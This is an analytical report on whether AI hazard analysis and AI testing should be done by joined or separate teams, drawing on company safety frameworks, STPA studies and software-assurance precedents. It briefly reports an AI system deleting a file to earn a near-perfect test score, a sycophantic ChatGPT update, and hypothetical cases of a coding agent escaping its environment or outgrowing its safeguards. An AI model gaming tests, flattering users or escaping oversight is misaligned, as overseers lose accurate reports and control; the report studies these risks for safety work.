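# What is lost when AI hazard analysis and AI testing are done by separate teams

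## What hazard analysis and testing each do, and how they depend on each other

Hazard analysis and testing are two ways of finding out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is dangerous. In hazard analysis, analysts reason about the system in a structured way to find hazards and how they could arise. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to serious loss if conditions around it are bad. Testing means running the system and recording what it does. Companies that build the most capable AI models do both before a release, often with different people. Analysts can then describe a danger that nobody tests, or testers can see something odd that no analyst follows up. But separation may also be useful, because testers who share every assumption of the analysts would find it hard to notice a wrong one.

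### What goes in and what comes out

Hazard analysts work from descriptions of the model, the product it sits in, who might use or attack it, what has gone wrong before, and how experts think a relevant attack would proceed. In AI and computer security, the written account they produce is usually a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and with what capabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) places threat modelling within a larger task, risk modelling, which has two parts. Scenario building traces the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation puts a likelihood and a severity on those steps.

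Touzet and colleagues reserve the term "threat modelling" for scenarios in which an adversary intends the harm. Companies use it more loosely. OpenAI's job advertisement *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* calls for threat models of both misuse and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. Safety engineers in other fields have methods for analysing hazards that involve no attacker, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control and feedback.

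Testers need a model they can run, some tasks, and a way of judging the outcome. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming is open-ended testing in which people or machines try to make a system fail or cause harm. An evaluation with fixed tasks can only test for things somebody thought of beforehand, whereas a red team can change direction when something looks promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, counts this flexibility as red-teaming's main advantage. It also warns that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low. A red team's results depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds of attack, and which tools the model can use.

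As Touzet and colleagues put it, capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. The danger added by an AI model that writes good malicious code depends on who wants the code, which targets they choose and what defences they meet. Testers therefore need analysts to interpret the scores, and analysts need testers to find out whether the model can perform the step that a scenario depends on.

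The threat modeller in OpenAI's advertisement would work closely with the technical staff who run capability evaluations, to make sure that the evaluations cover the severe risks. But several groups test a new model. They look for different things, and only some of them start from a threat model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of a failed update to ChatGPT, lists the checks that a new model goes through. Staff run automated question sets and safety evaluations, in-house experts spend time talking to the model, and a small number of users try it out. For the most capable models, OpenAI also tests whether they can help with cyberattacks and bioweapons, and brings in red-teamers from inside and outside the company.

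### From a threat model to a test

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example of turning a description of a danger into a test. In the example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The worry is that the system could enable software developers with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure. Gekker and colleagues, who work at the evaluation company Pattern Labs, go from this worry to a test in four steps.

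They begin with the official's decision. Experts will read the results and advise the official, so the test need not produce an automatic verdict. The official cares only about the coming year and infrastructure in one jurisdiction, so if that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nobody has to write a nuclear scenario.

The next step is the threat scenario. In the example, the official is concerned about insiders, meaning developers who work for the power company or water utility they attack. All types of infrastructure are still in scope.

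The scenario then determines the critical capability, the ability that would decide whether the attack succeeds. To find it, Gekker and colleagues look for what slows attackers down, what is hardest to do, or what would let an attack grow in scale. An insider can already program and knows the network, so neither general programming nor researching the target from outside is critical. But the insider may lack skill at lateral movement, which means getting from one computer inside a network to more important ones while still being able to run malicious code.

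Last, they set a threshold. Code that ordinary security products would catch does no harm in a well-monitored network, so it should not count. Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at code that achieves lateral movement and causes damage, for instance by wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. Testers could try the code against the security products that infrastructure operators in the jurisdiction must install. The experts should agree on the threshold while they design the test, because arguing about it after the results are in does much more harm. Company policies contain similar capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

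The 10% figure makes sense only alongside the choices that led to it. If the official were worried about outsiders, research on the target would become critical, and a test of lateral movement alone would miss it. Testers can also go wrong by choosing a ready-made test without a threat model. Gekker and colleagues mention a student hacking competition that several groups have used to measure the cyber abilities of AI models. Some of its puzzles, such as finding a path through a maze, have little to do with attacking computer systems.

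### From a test result back to the threat model

Hazard analysis also needs information from testing. According to Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), risk models guide the company's red-teaming and evaluations, while open-ended red-teaming and incident monitoring help it find risks that it does not yet track. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more routine way for tests to inform the analysis. Developers often test for a "bottleneck", a single ability that experts believe stands between an attacker and severe harm. The lateral-movement test is one example. Developers can also simulate a long stretch of the attack, for example by giving novices a set of laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. If the novices succeed with the model's help even though the model failed the bottleneck test, the experts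 probably chose the wrong bottleneck.

Sometimes a test result is a surprise. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked its model Mythos Preview to look overnight for ways of taking over a computer remotely. By morning they had a complete, working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to carry out an attack. Like the people in the Pattern Labs example, these engineers were capable developers without security expertise. An analyst who had assumed that such people were held back mainly by their inability to write exploits would now have to drop that assumption, count many more potential attackers, and ask what obstacles remain.

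The tests had to change as well. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) recall that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) was hard enough to measure the large language model (LLM). Earlier benchmarks mostly stopped once a model had shown that a flaw existed. Academic researchers soon published harder ones. One of them, ExploitBench, splits the making of an exploit into 16 abilities and uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview got as far as running code of its choice on 21 of the 41. So a test result changed an assumption about attackers, and researchers then built new tests around the harder task. Some developers promise to update their tests in this way as a matter of policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*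 (2025) quotes one company framework that commits its developer to designing new assessments whenever it identifies new threat scenarios.

Testers may not recognize a surprising result as evidence of danger. Gekker and colleagues describe an AI system whose output had to match the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, submitted nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. They correctly present this as a flaw in the test, and a tester would sensibly fix the scoring. A hazard analyst might also see a system that destroys the standard people use to judge it. Whether anyone draws that second conclusion depends on whether an analyst hears about the episode.

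### Modelled or not, tested or not

Together, hazard analysis and testing give four possible situations for any danger. The examples below draw on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's account of the failed ChatGPT update that made the model sycophantic (too eager to please), and work by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| | Somebody tests it | Nobody tests it |
|---|---|---|
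| **Analysts have described it** | An AI system breaks into a company network: AISI runs a simulated attack | **Untested threat:** AI-driven influence operations, which OpenAI leaves mainly to monitoring after release |
| **Analysts have not described it** | **Unmodelled finding:** testers' sense, before the ChatGPT update, that something was "off" | Heavy reliance on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, as OpenAI saw it in hindsight |

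An untested threat is one that the analysis describes but no test measures. Developers may leave a threat untested on purpose. OpenAI argues that model evaluations before release are a poor tool against influence operations, and that monitoring how people use the system works better. It also says that its approach to manipulation is at an early stage, so its analysis of this threat is limited too. Whether a threat counts as untested also depends on which tests are included. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) examined 194,955 questions from public benchmarks and found none on the abilities central to loss of control, but a company may have private tests for those abilities.

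An unmodelled finding is something that people observe in testing or use but that is not in any hazard analysis and is never added to one. The ChatGPT case only partly fits its place in the table. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked it, so sycophancy itself was an untested threat. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off but did not flag it as sycophancy. The results of the automated evaluations and the user trial looked good, and OpenAI launched the update in late April 2025. It began to withdraw the update within days.

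The two remaining cells also need care. AISI's simulated attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across a network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. But the network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it would only partly test the Pattern Labs scenario, which depends entirely on getting past security products. Examples of dangers that nobody has described or tested can be given only after the fact. Even personal advice fits loosely, since OpenAI says only that it was not a primary focus, not that nobody had thought of it.

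### Tests that go out of date

A danger can also stay listed in the top left cell after it no longer belongs there. Suppose a team builds the lateral-movement test for a chatbot that writes code, which an insider then has to copy and run. Later the company lets the same model run commands by itself. The model may still pass the test, but the test measures the threat as analysts described it before this change. The attacker now needs less skill and less time, and the model can correct its own mistakes along the way.

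The Frontier Model Forum describes a milder version of the problem, in which a model fails a bottleneck test with today's tools but would pass with tools that appear a few months later. A model can also change while its name stays the same. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI accordingly treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Microsoft repeats its screening tests at least every six months, and repeats its in-depth assessment whenever a deployed model's risks change materially. Repeating a test will show that a model has improved, but because the task stays the same, somebody has to go back to the threat model to find out whether the threat description is out of date.

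### What "separate" can mean

Analysis and testing can be separate in more than one way. In the simplest case, different people do the work, as with OpenAI's threat modeller and its evaluation staff, but they can still report to one manager. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness whose duties would include both developing threat models and running capability evaluations. If the two groups have different managers, each has its own priorities and budget, and disputes about which test to build have to go to someone more senior.

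Hazard analysis and testing can happen at different times even when one person does both. Analysts can write a threat model before training starts. Testers can run benchmarks during training, as Microsoft does, but the more thorough tests often come near the end of development. Testing for bottlenecks at that stage takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, according to the Frontier Model Forum. That leaves little time to rethink the threats. The work can also be recorded separately, with scenarios in one file, test results in another and no link between them. A safety case is one document that should link them. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Different companies or public bodies can also do the two jobs, as when a developer writes the threat model and an outside firm runs the tests.

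The separation discussed here is between analysts and testers. The Frontier Model Forum describes a different separation when it reports that most leading developers keep their assessment teams apart from the teams that build models. Threat modellers and testers at such a company may work together or separately.

Separation also differs from independence, which is a tester or reviewer's freedom from the assumptions, interests and authority of the people whose work they check. A test team with its own manager and office is separate from the analysts, but it still depends on their assumptions if it tests only the threats they list. An outside body that writes its own threat models and runs its own tests combines the two activities and can be fully independent of the developer, but it has nobody outside to check its threat models.

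## Theory: the case for joining the two teams and the case for keeping them apart

Analysts and testers who work together can quickly share what they learn, but they are more likely to make the same mistake than if they worked apart. Most arguments for either arrangement come from writing on related questions, such as what evaluations can show or who should check spacecraft software, and some apply to analysts and testers better than others.

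### Why join them

Evaluators cannot write a test for a danger they have not thought of. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) counts this among the basic limits of evaluations and argues that if the threat modelling is inadequate, evaluators will overlook risks however carefully they run the tests. Barnett and Thiergart expect the problem to get worse, because AI systems may be good at things that people are not. For instance, a language model also trained on genomic data might spot a biological threat that no human analyst would list.

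Barnett and Thiergart set a demanding standard for evaluations of deliberate misuse. If evaluators try to do harm with a model and fail, the result is reassuring only if real attackers would do no better, so the evaluators have to out-think the attackers. A developer can help them by providing a version of the model without safety training, or by letting them train it further on dangerous tasks. But if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), attackers can also remove its safety training or train it further. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, though perhaps not a hostile state, whose abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats or failed to bring out everything a model could do. Testers who know little about how attackers operate are even less likely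 to meet the standard, and at an AI company the people who do know are likely to be the threat modellers.

Analysts need facts about the model that they cannot get by reasoning, and a score without context may mislead them. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one common type of memory flaw on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. An analyst who had used the 5% figure in a risk estimate would have been badly wrong. A tester working with the analyst could have warned that the figure might rise sharply with better tools.

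Touzet and colleagues find that most published work treats scenario building and risk estimation separately. People tend to quantify whatever is easy to measure, with little regard for the scenario. Touzet and colleagues would instead have analysts start with experts' estimates of how likely each step is, then revise them as evaluations, red-team results and incidents come in. This is a good argument for connecting the two kinds of work, but it doesn't show that one team has to do both, since a separate testing team could send its results to the analysts every week.

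Separate teams have to send each other their findings and read what they receive. A handover failure occurs when one team knows something the other needs but doesn't get it across, and it can happen in either direction. Dividing up an organization can by itself keep information from people who need it, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy. Information can also arrive too late. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reports the US Air Force's experience that the further a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them. The Air Force was describing developers and checkers, but a threat modeller who hears of a surprising test result a month after release has the same problem.

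### Why keep them apart

In the earlier example of insiders at a power company, if the analysts wrongly believe that insiders can already move around the whole network, they will not ask for a test of lateral movement. Testers who accept the analysts' picture of the attack will not add one, so both teams will miss the hazard because they rely on the same assumption. Testers who work out for themselves how an attack would go might notice the mistake.

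Engineers use this argument to justify independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification means checking that a system matches its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. In its standard for this work, the professional body IEEE (2005) wants checkers to have a "fresh viewpoint", because people too close to a solution overlook subtle errors. The checkers should form their own understanding of the problem and, where they can afford it, use their own tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they should first make sure its errors cannot hide errors in the software. Similarly, an AI company's analysts and testers might share a simulated network that makes attacks look harder than they are.

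According to NASA's software handbook, new analysis approaches, tools and perspectives uncovered problems with the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, even though NASA's best engineers had worked on both. These problems could have had severe consequences, including for the crew. However, the new perspectives came together with new methods, so it is hard to know how much independence contributed.

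Analysts also want to be proved right. Those who have argued that a model cannot help an attacker may be too quick to accept the model's failure on a test as proof, and those who have spent a year warning about a danger may see it in an ambiguous result. A tester with no stake in the threat model is better placed to judge the results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to whole companies. It points out that companies "grading their own homework" have a poor record in many industries, and proposes outside auditors free of commercial and political influence. The auditors, it says, should be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of just confirming the ones a company has picked. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) is more cautious in its report on third-party assessments, but agrees that outsiders can add "methodological independence"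 in appropriate cases.

These proposals protect against a company's interest in a good result. Two teams inside the company share that interest even if they work separately. Separating threat modellers from testers may guard against pride in one's own analysis, but it does much less to counter pressure to launch. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to do more than test. They argue that risk comes from models, hardware and company decisions together, and that somebody who evaluates one component in isolation can easily draw the wrong conclusion about the whole.

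### Independent of whom?

IEEE divides independence into three kinds. Technical independence means that the checkers had no part in the development and reach their own view of the problem. Managerial independence means that they belong to a different organization from the developers and decide what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget and so cannot spend it on something else when a project runs late. IEEE describes five common arrangements that combine the three kinds to different degrees.

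| Arrangement | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organization | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the firm running the whole project | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organization, working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably people not on the project | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
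| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working side by side with the project team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The integrated arrangement is a deliberate compromise. The checkers keep their own managers and budget, but they attend the developers' reviews and comment on unfinished work. This gives the developers fast feedback, at the risk that the checkers pick up the developers' assumptions. Embedded checkers also give fast feedback, but the National Research Council warned that they are open to peer pressure and may unconsciously approve a group's faulty decisions.

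All five arrangements require checkers to be independent of the developers, but none requires hazard analysts to be independent of testers. IEEE lists both hazard analysis and testing as verification and validation tasks. (This is from the 2004 edition. IEEE (2025) is a newer one.) NASA's *SWE-141*, which requires IV&V on the agency's most important projects, bars any company associated with the developer from doing the work, because developers may have conflicts of interest or biases they are unaware of. Yet the same independent provider checks both that the project has identified the ways software could cause a hazard and that its test plans and results are adequate. An AI company therefore cannot cite IV&V as a precedent for separating threat modellers from testers. It can only borrow the reasoning about fresh viewpoints, which may not apply to analysts as it does to developers.

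Aviation has a division closer to the one at AI companies. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C, the guidance for software on aircraft. Safety assessors, working in a separate process, decide how critical each piece of software is, from level A, where a fault could be catastrophic, down to level E. The software engineers then have to show that the program meets its requirements, and at the higher levels they must do some of this "with independence". The engineers rely on the safety assessors' work. If the requirements overlook a dangerous state, the engineers can follow the guidance fully and still build an unsafe program. If the assessors wrongly put critical software at level D, the engineers are more likely to miss serious errors, because level D requires fewer checks.

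DO-178C does require engineers to pass any requirements they add during development back to the safety assessors. Even so, Holloway and Graydon wonder whether the two processes can stay separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions, or will need "a more intimate relationship". Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes soon gave investigators reason to examine this kind of link.

### An illustration with invented numbers

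A small calculation helps to show when separation is worth its price. All the numbers in it are made up. Suppose a new AI system has 1,000 hazards. Analysts miss a hazard with probability *a*, and testers miss it with probability *t*. If both find it, the company acts on it. If neither does, the hazard is lost, meaning that nobody acts on it. If only one side finds it, the news has to reach the other side, and with probability *h* it does not, so the hazard is lost as well. The share of hazards lost is then

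P(both miss) + *h* × P(exactly one misses).

Suppose the analysts and the testers each miss a hazard with probability 0.3 (*a* = *t* = 0.3). Suppose also that they work in separate teams and their errors are independent, so a miss by the analysts makes a miss by the testers no more likely. Both teams then miss a hazard with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and exactly one misses it with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If half of the handovers fail (*h* = 0.5), the share of hazards lost is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.30.

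In a joined team, people talk to each other, so let *h* fall to 0.1. But they also come to think alike. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that both sides miss exactly the same hazards. For two events of this kind, the probability that both happen is

*a* × *t* + correlation × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *t*(1 − *t*)).

The square root is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so both teams miss a hazard with probability 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195. The analysts miss 0.3 of the hazards, so they alone miss 0.3 − 0.195 = 0.105. The testers alone also miss 0.105, so exactly one team misses a hazard with probability 0.21. The share of hazards lost is 0.195 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.216.

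| Out of 1,000 hazards | Both miss | Only one side finds | Lost in handover | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams, *h* = 0.5 | 90 | 420 | 210 | 300 |
| Separate teams, *h* = 0.2 | 90 | 420 | 84 | 174 |
| Joined team, *h* = 0.1 | 195 | 210 | 21 | 216 |

Joining the teams more than doubles the number of hazards that both sides miss, but it still loses fewer hazards overall than separate teams that fail at half of their handovers. The two arrangements do equally well when 0.09 + 0.42*h* = 0.216, which gives *h* = 0.30. Separation is therefore better if the teams lose fewer than 30% of the hazards that only one of them finds.

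At *h* = 0.5, independence has no benefit. Suppose there are two hazards, X and Y. If both teams miss X and both find Y, the company loses one hazard. If the analysts miss only X and the testers miss only Y, only one team knows about any given hazard, and half of the handovers fail, so the company still loses one on average. Independence turns shared misses into hazards that one team knows about, which helps only if that team usually succeeds in telling the other.

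### How independent are separate teams?

The calculation assumed that the two teams' errors are unrelated, which favors separate teams. Researchers have studied a similar problem in critical software, where separate groups write versions of the same program in the hope that the versions will not fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* recounts Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that the versions do fail together because some inputs are harder than others for every group to handle.

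The same could well be true of hazards. Suppose half of them are easy and half are hard, and each team misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each team's average miss rate is still 0.3. But even if the teams never speak to each other, the probability that both miss a hazard is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.13, not 0.09. Separation now beats the joined team only if *h* is below about 0.25.

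Analysts and testers use different methods, so hazards that are hard for one team to find may be easy for the other. If the analysts miss 50% of one half of the hazards and 10% of the other half, and the testers do the reverse, only 5% of all the hazards are missed by both teams. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows that the benefit of combining techniques depends on how good each one is and on how they depend on each other. A joined team can also use different methods, so it may keep some of this protection.

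Separate testers lack this protection if they test only what is on the analysts' list. If both miss rates are 0.3, the company misses 300 of 1,000 hazards even when every handover succeeds.

### What the evidence would have to supply

The calculation leaves out cost, although a company could spend the money for a second team on improving the first. It also leaves out time, so a finding that arrives after release counts as a success. It doesn't include incentives either, and a company under pressure may fail to act on a hazard that both teams have reported. Finally, it gives every hazard the same weight, although one route to a catastrophe could matter more than hundreds of minor faults.

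The calculation also holds *a* and *t* fixed, which may matter more than any of these. Threat modellers could teach testers where to look, and testers could correct the modellers' ideas about what an AI model can do. If joining reduced both miss rates from 0.3 to 0.2, with the correlation still at 0.5, the joined team would lose 136 hazards out of 1,000 instead of 216. Separate teams would then do better only if *h* were below about 0.11.

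To choose between separate and joined teams, a company would need to know, for each arrangement, how often each side misses a hazard, how often both miss the same one, and how often a hazard known to one side is lost in the handover to the other. The last of these should be the easiest to find out. Somebody with access to both sides' records could list the hazards that appear in only one set and check what happened to each.

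Hazards that both teams miss are much harder to count, because neither team records them. Even for programs, where researchers can count failures, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concluded that separately written versions bring some gain in reliability, but that people disagree about how much, and that the dependence between the versions is hard to assess. For AI systems, shared misses are discovered when an outside reviewer finds one or something goes wrong. An accident investigation can explain in detail how both teams missed a hazard, but it cannot show how often they miss one, because it starts from a failure.

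## Hazard analyses of AI systems: what they find that model tests do not

Analysts can look for hazards that testers have missed without waiting for an accident. Since 2023, several researchers have applied methods from safety engineering to AI systems. Many of the hazards they describe lie outside the model, for instance in how one team passes safety requirements to another, so nobody would find them just by running the model. But the researchers did not compare their lists with test results for the same systems, which limits what a company can learn about its two teams from their work.

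### The steps of STPA

Most of this work uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Its handbook, by Leveson and Thomas (2018), opens with accidents in which no part of the system had failed. The Mars Polar Lander's software used sensors in the legs to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. The sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Checking the sensors and the software separately against their specifications would have found nothing wrong.

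STPA analysts study how the parts of a system, including people and whole departments, control each other. They begin with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, and then look for the hazards that could lead to them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies this method to a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI coding agent, a model that writes and runs code with some independence. The paper lists eight hazards and six losses, among them the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. Hazard H-4 is that the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do or how independently it works.

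H-4 meets the handbook's requirement that a hazard be a state the company can prevent. An intruder would not count as a hazard, because the company cannot control whether one turns up. Inverting H-4 gives the constraint that the safeguards must always be at least as strong as the model's abilities require. If the company breaks this constraint, Carlucci and colleagues say it must notice the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to work that the existing ones can cover. If harm has already occurred, it must halt the model, audit everything the model did in the meantime, and check the safeguards before restarting it.

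Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a process model, its picture of what it controls. The diagram for the generic company has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the coding agent, which controls the codebase. The safety team can, for example, shut down a running copy of the agent.

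The analysts then check each control action for the four ways Leveson and Thomas say it could lead to a hazard. The controller may fail to take the action, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the generic company, one unsafe control action is that the safety team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output.

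The last step is to write loss scenarios, STPA's term for explanations of why this would happen. The safety team may see the danger at once but need an approval that takes too long, or a warning may sit in a queue. No component has failed in either scenario. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios for all the unsafe control actions, and a second copy of the model to sort them into about 30 general types.

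### When the test result is the feedback

The STPA diagram for the generic company contains no evaluation team. Yet H-4 depends on evaluations, because a company can match its safeguards to a model's abilities only if somebody has measured those abilities. Suppose a safety officer decides how closely staff must supervise the coding agent, from approving every command to letting it work alone for hours. The control action is to tighten supervision, the feedback is a report from the evaluation team, and the process model is the officer's belief about what the current version of the agent can do.

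In this example, a new version of the model can escape the restricted environment it runs in, which the old version could not do. In the handbook's format, the unsafe control action is: "The safety officer does not tighten supervision when the deployed model can escape its environment [H-4]." Leveson and Thomas say the "when" clause must describe the true situation, not what the controller believes. The reasons for a mistaken belief belong in the loss scenarios. The scenarios in the table are invented, but they follow types of feedback failure that Carlucci and colleagues list.

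| Problem with the result | Loss scenario | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Staff start using the new version two weeks before the evaluators report | Evaluators finish the escape test before staff get access, or the officer keeps supervision at its strictest until they do |
| Missing | Evaluators measure coding skill, and nobody tests for escape | Evaluators test for escape in a copy of the environment that staff use |
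| Wrong measure | The model does badly on written questions about computer security | Evaluators have the model attempt an escape, with the tools that staff give it |
| Out of date | The report describes the previous version | Every report names the version, and evaluators repeat the test after each update |
| Misread | The model did not escape in one attempt per task, and the officer concludes that it cannot | The report gives the number of attempts, and analysts and evaluators agree beforehand which result calls for tighter supervision |

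The "wrong measure" row has a counterpart in the handbook's main example, an aircraft's brakes. A sensor can correctly measure a wheel speed of zero because the wheels have locked, while the aircraft is still sliding down the runway. Written questions may be just as misleading about escape, even if evaluators mark the answers perfectly.

A scenario is incomplete until it explains what went wrong with the feedback, because the fix depends on the cause. The report may be late because evaluators receive the model on the same day as everyone else, in which case they need earlier access. But if it is late because it waits a week for a manager's signature, earlier access won't shorten that wait.

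Only the "missing" and "wrong measure" rows call for a new kind of test. The others are mostly handover failures, which call for changes to when evaluators test, what they write down, and who agrees on what it means. Even with an excellent escape test, the company could still end up in H-4. It could check for handover failures with a drill in which evaluators send the officer an alarming but fictitious result and measure how long it takes for supervision to change.

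### Gaps in what companies publish

Carlucci and colleagues applied two more methods to the same generic company. One, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is for systems that exist mainly on paper. They combined company safety frameworks, risk reports and current law into one description of how a developer controls its models. Then they checked whether every control action had someone to carry it out and a way for that person to see its effect. The resulting table has 21 rows, and they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

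For four control actions, the sources name nobody who carries them out:

- keeping the rules on what the model may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of the model
- pausing or restricting the model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the risk assessment and the incident reports, so outsiders might expect to be able to find out who is responsible for them.

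The table also lists no feedback for two decisions by the company's safety officer: how far to scale up models and their use, and whether to allow temporary use of a model before a full audit is complete. This is the same loop as in the example above. Company frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds, so test results presumably reach somebody, but the table shows no channel by which they reach the officer.

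One finding looks weaker than the rest. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the published record identifies someone who can expand a model's deployment but no one who can restrict it. Yet their own table lists restricting deployment among the safety officer's decisions.

With the other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), analysts look for harm that can build up while everybody does their job more or less as intended. One pattern leads to H-4. When the company replaces its model, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. This could happen if staff get the new model before testers have finished with it. Another pattern develops over months, as staff collect exceptions to the access rules, reviewers have more code to read in the same number of hours, and the same pressure to get work done weakens each safeguard a little. The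 model and its test scores could stay the same throughout.

All of this comes from public documents about an invented company. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a real developer may have an owner for each of the four actions without saying so. They kept the diagrams simple on purpose, and they expect that other analysts with the same sources would draw different control structures and list different hazards. They also warn that the language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered. FRAM is meant for people who can watch the work being done, but the team had only descriptions of how it is supposed to go. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so it would not cover an agent deliberately evading them.

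### Adding a method to an existing analysis

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) starts from a safety case sketch that others had published for an AI agent that does research inside a company. The danger in the sketch is that the agent sends confidential code to outsiders. According to Mylius, AI companies say that they identify hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but they do not describe a step-by-step method. The paper examines what such a method would add.

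Mylius followed one of 18 listed hazards through the STPA steps and worked out loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions. Some of the causes were technical, such as a software bug that goes unnoticed because nobody checks whether a command has worked. Others were organizational. Staff may see a problem but put off acting because a project is urgent, while the security team lacks the authority to insist. Mylius argues that the safety case would be stronger if it addressed these causes explicitly.

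However, the sketch was not intended to be complete, so almost anyone who spent more time on it could have added something. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might turn up the same causes. A second analyst would have to spend the same time on the sketch without STPA to show how much STPA contributed. STPA does provide a record of coverage. An analyst who works through the control actions one by one can show a colleague which ones are still unexamined, and workshop notes rarely allow that.

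Mylius also proposes that hazard analysis and evaluation inform each other. Test results would correct the process models, and incident reports would confirm or contradict the causes analysts proposed. The study did not test this, because its analysis covers only the period after deployment and leaves out the earlier red-teaming and evaluation.

### Earlier work on image generators and medicine

Problems between teams at AI developers had already been found with the same methods. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), to text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. FMEA analysts list what each component or step is supposed to do and how it could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores.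 In an invented example, a severe failure (9) that is rare (2) but hard to detect (8) scores 144, while a mild one (4) that is common (6) and easy to detect (2) scores 48, so the analysts would deal with the severe one first. STPA gives no such ranking because it does not estimate likelihood.

Rismani and colleagues interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate these models and held workshops with 15 artists who use them. They then analysed three stages, from preparing the training data to an artist's use of the finished product. For the training data, they listed 22 failures with FMEA and 22 unsafe control actions with STPA. For the stage at which developers combine the model with filters for prompts and images, they listed 14 failures and 16 unsafe control actions.

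The two lists are close in length but differ in content. Both included the risk that a filter for removing non-English text would also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use, making the product less useful to artists from those groups. Only the STPA list included the possibility that the staff responsible for ethical risks would send their filtering requirements to the product team too late.

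Testers could check the language filter by running it on a list of recent slang. They might also notice the effect of the late requirements, for instance if the model produced sexual images that a filter should have stopped. But the images would look the same if the requirements had arrived on time and an engineer had built the filter badly, so the company would still need something like the STPA analysis to work out how to prevent the next failure.

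The study is a poor comparison of the two methods because one author led all six analyses and could carry ideas from one to the next. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. Developers and artists supplied information but did not take part in the analyses.

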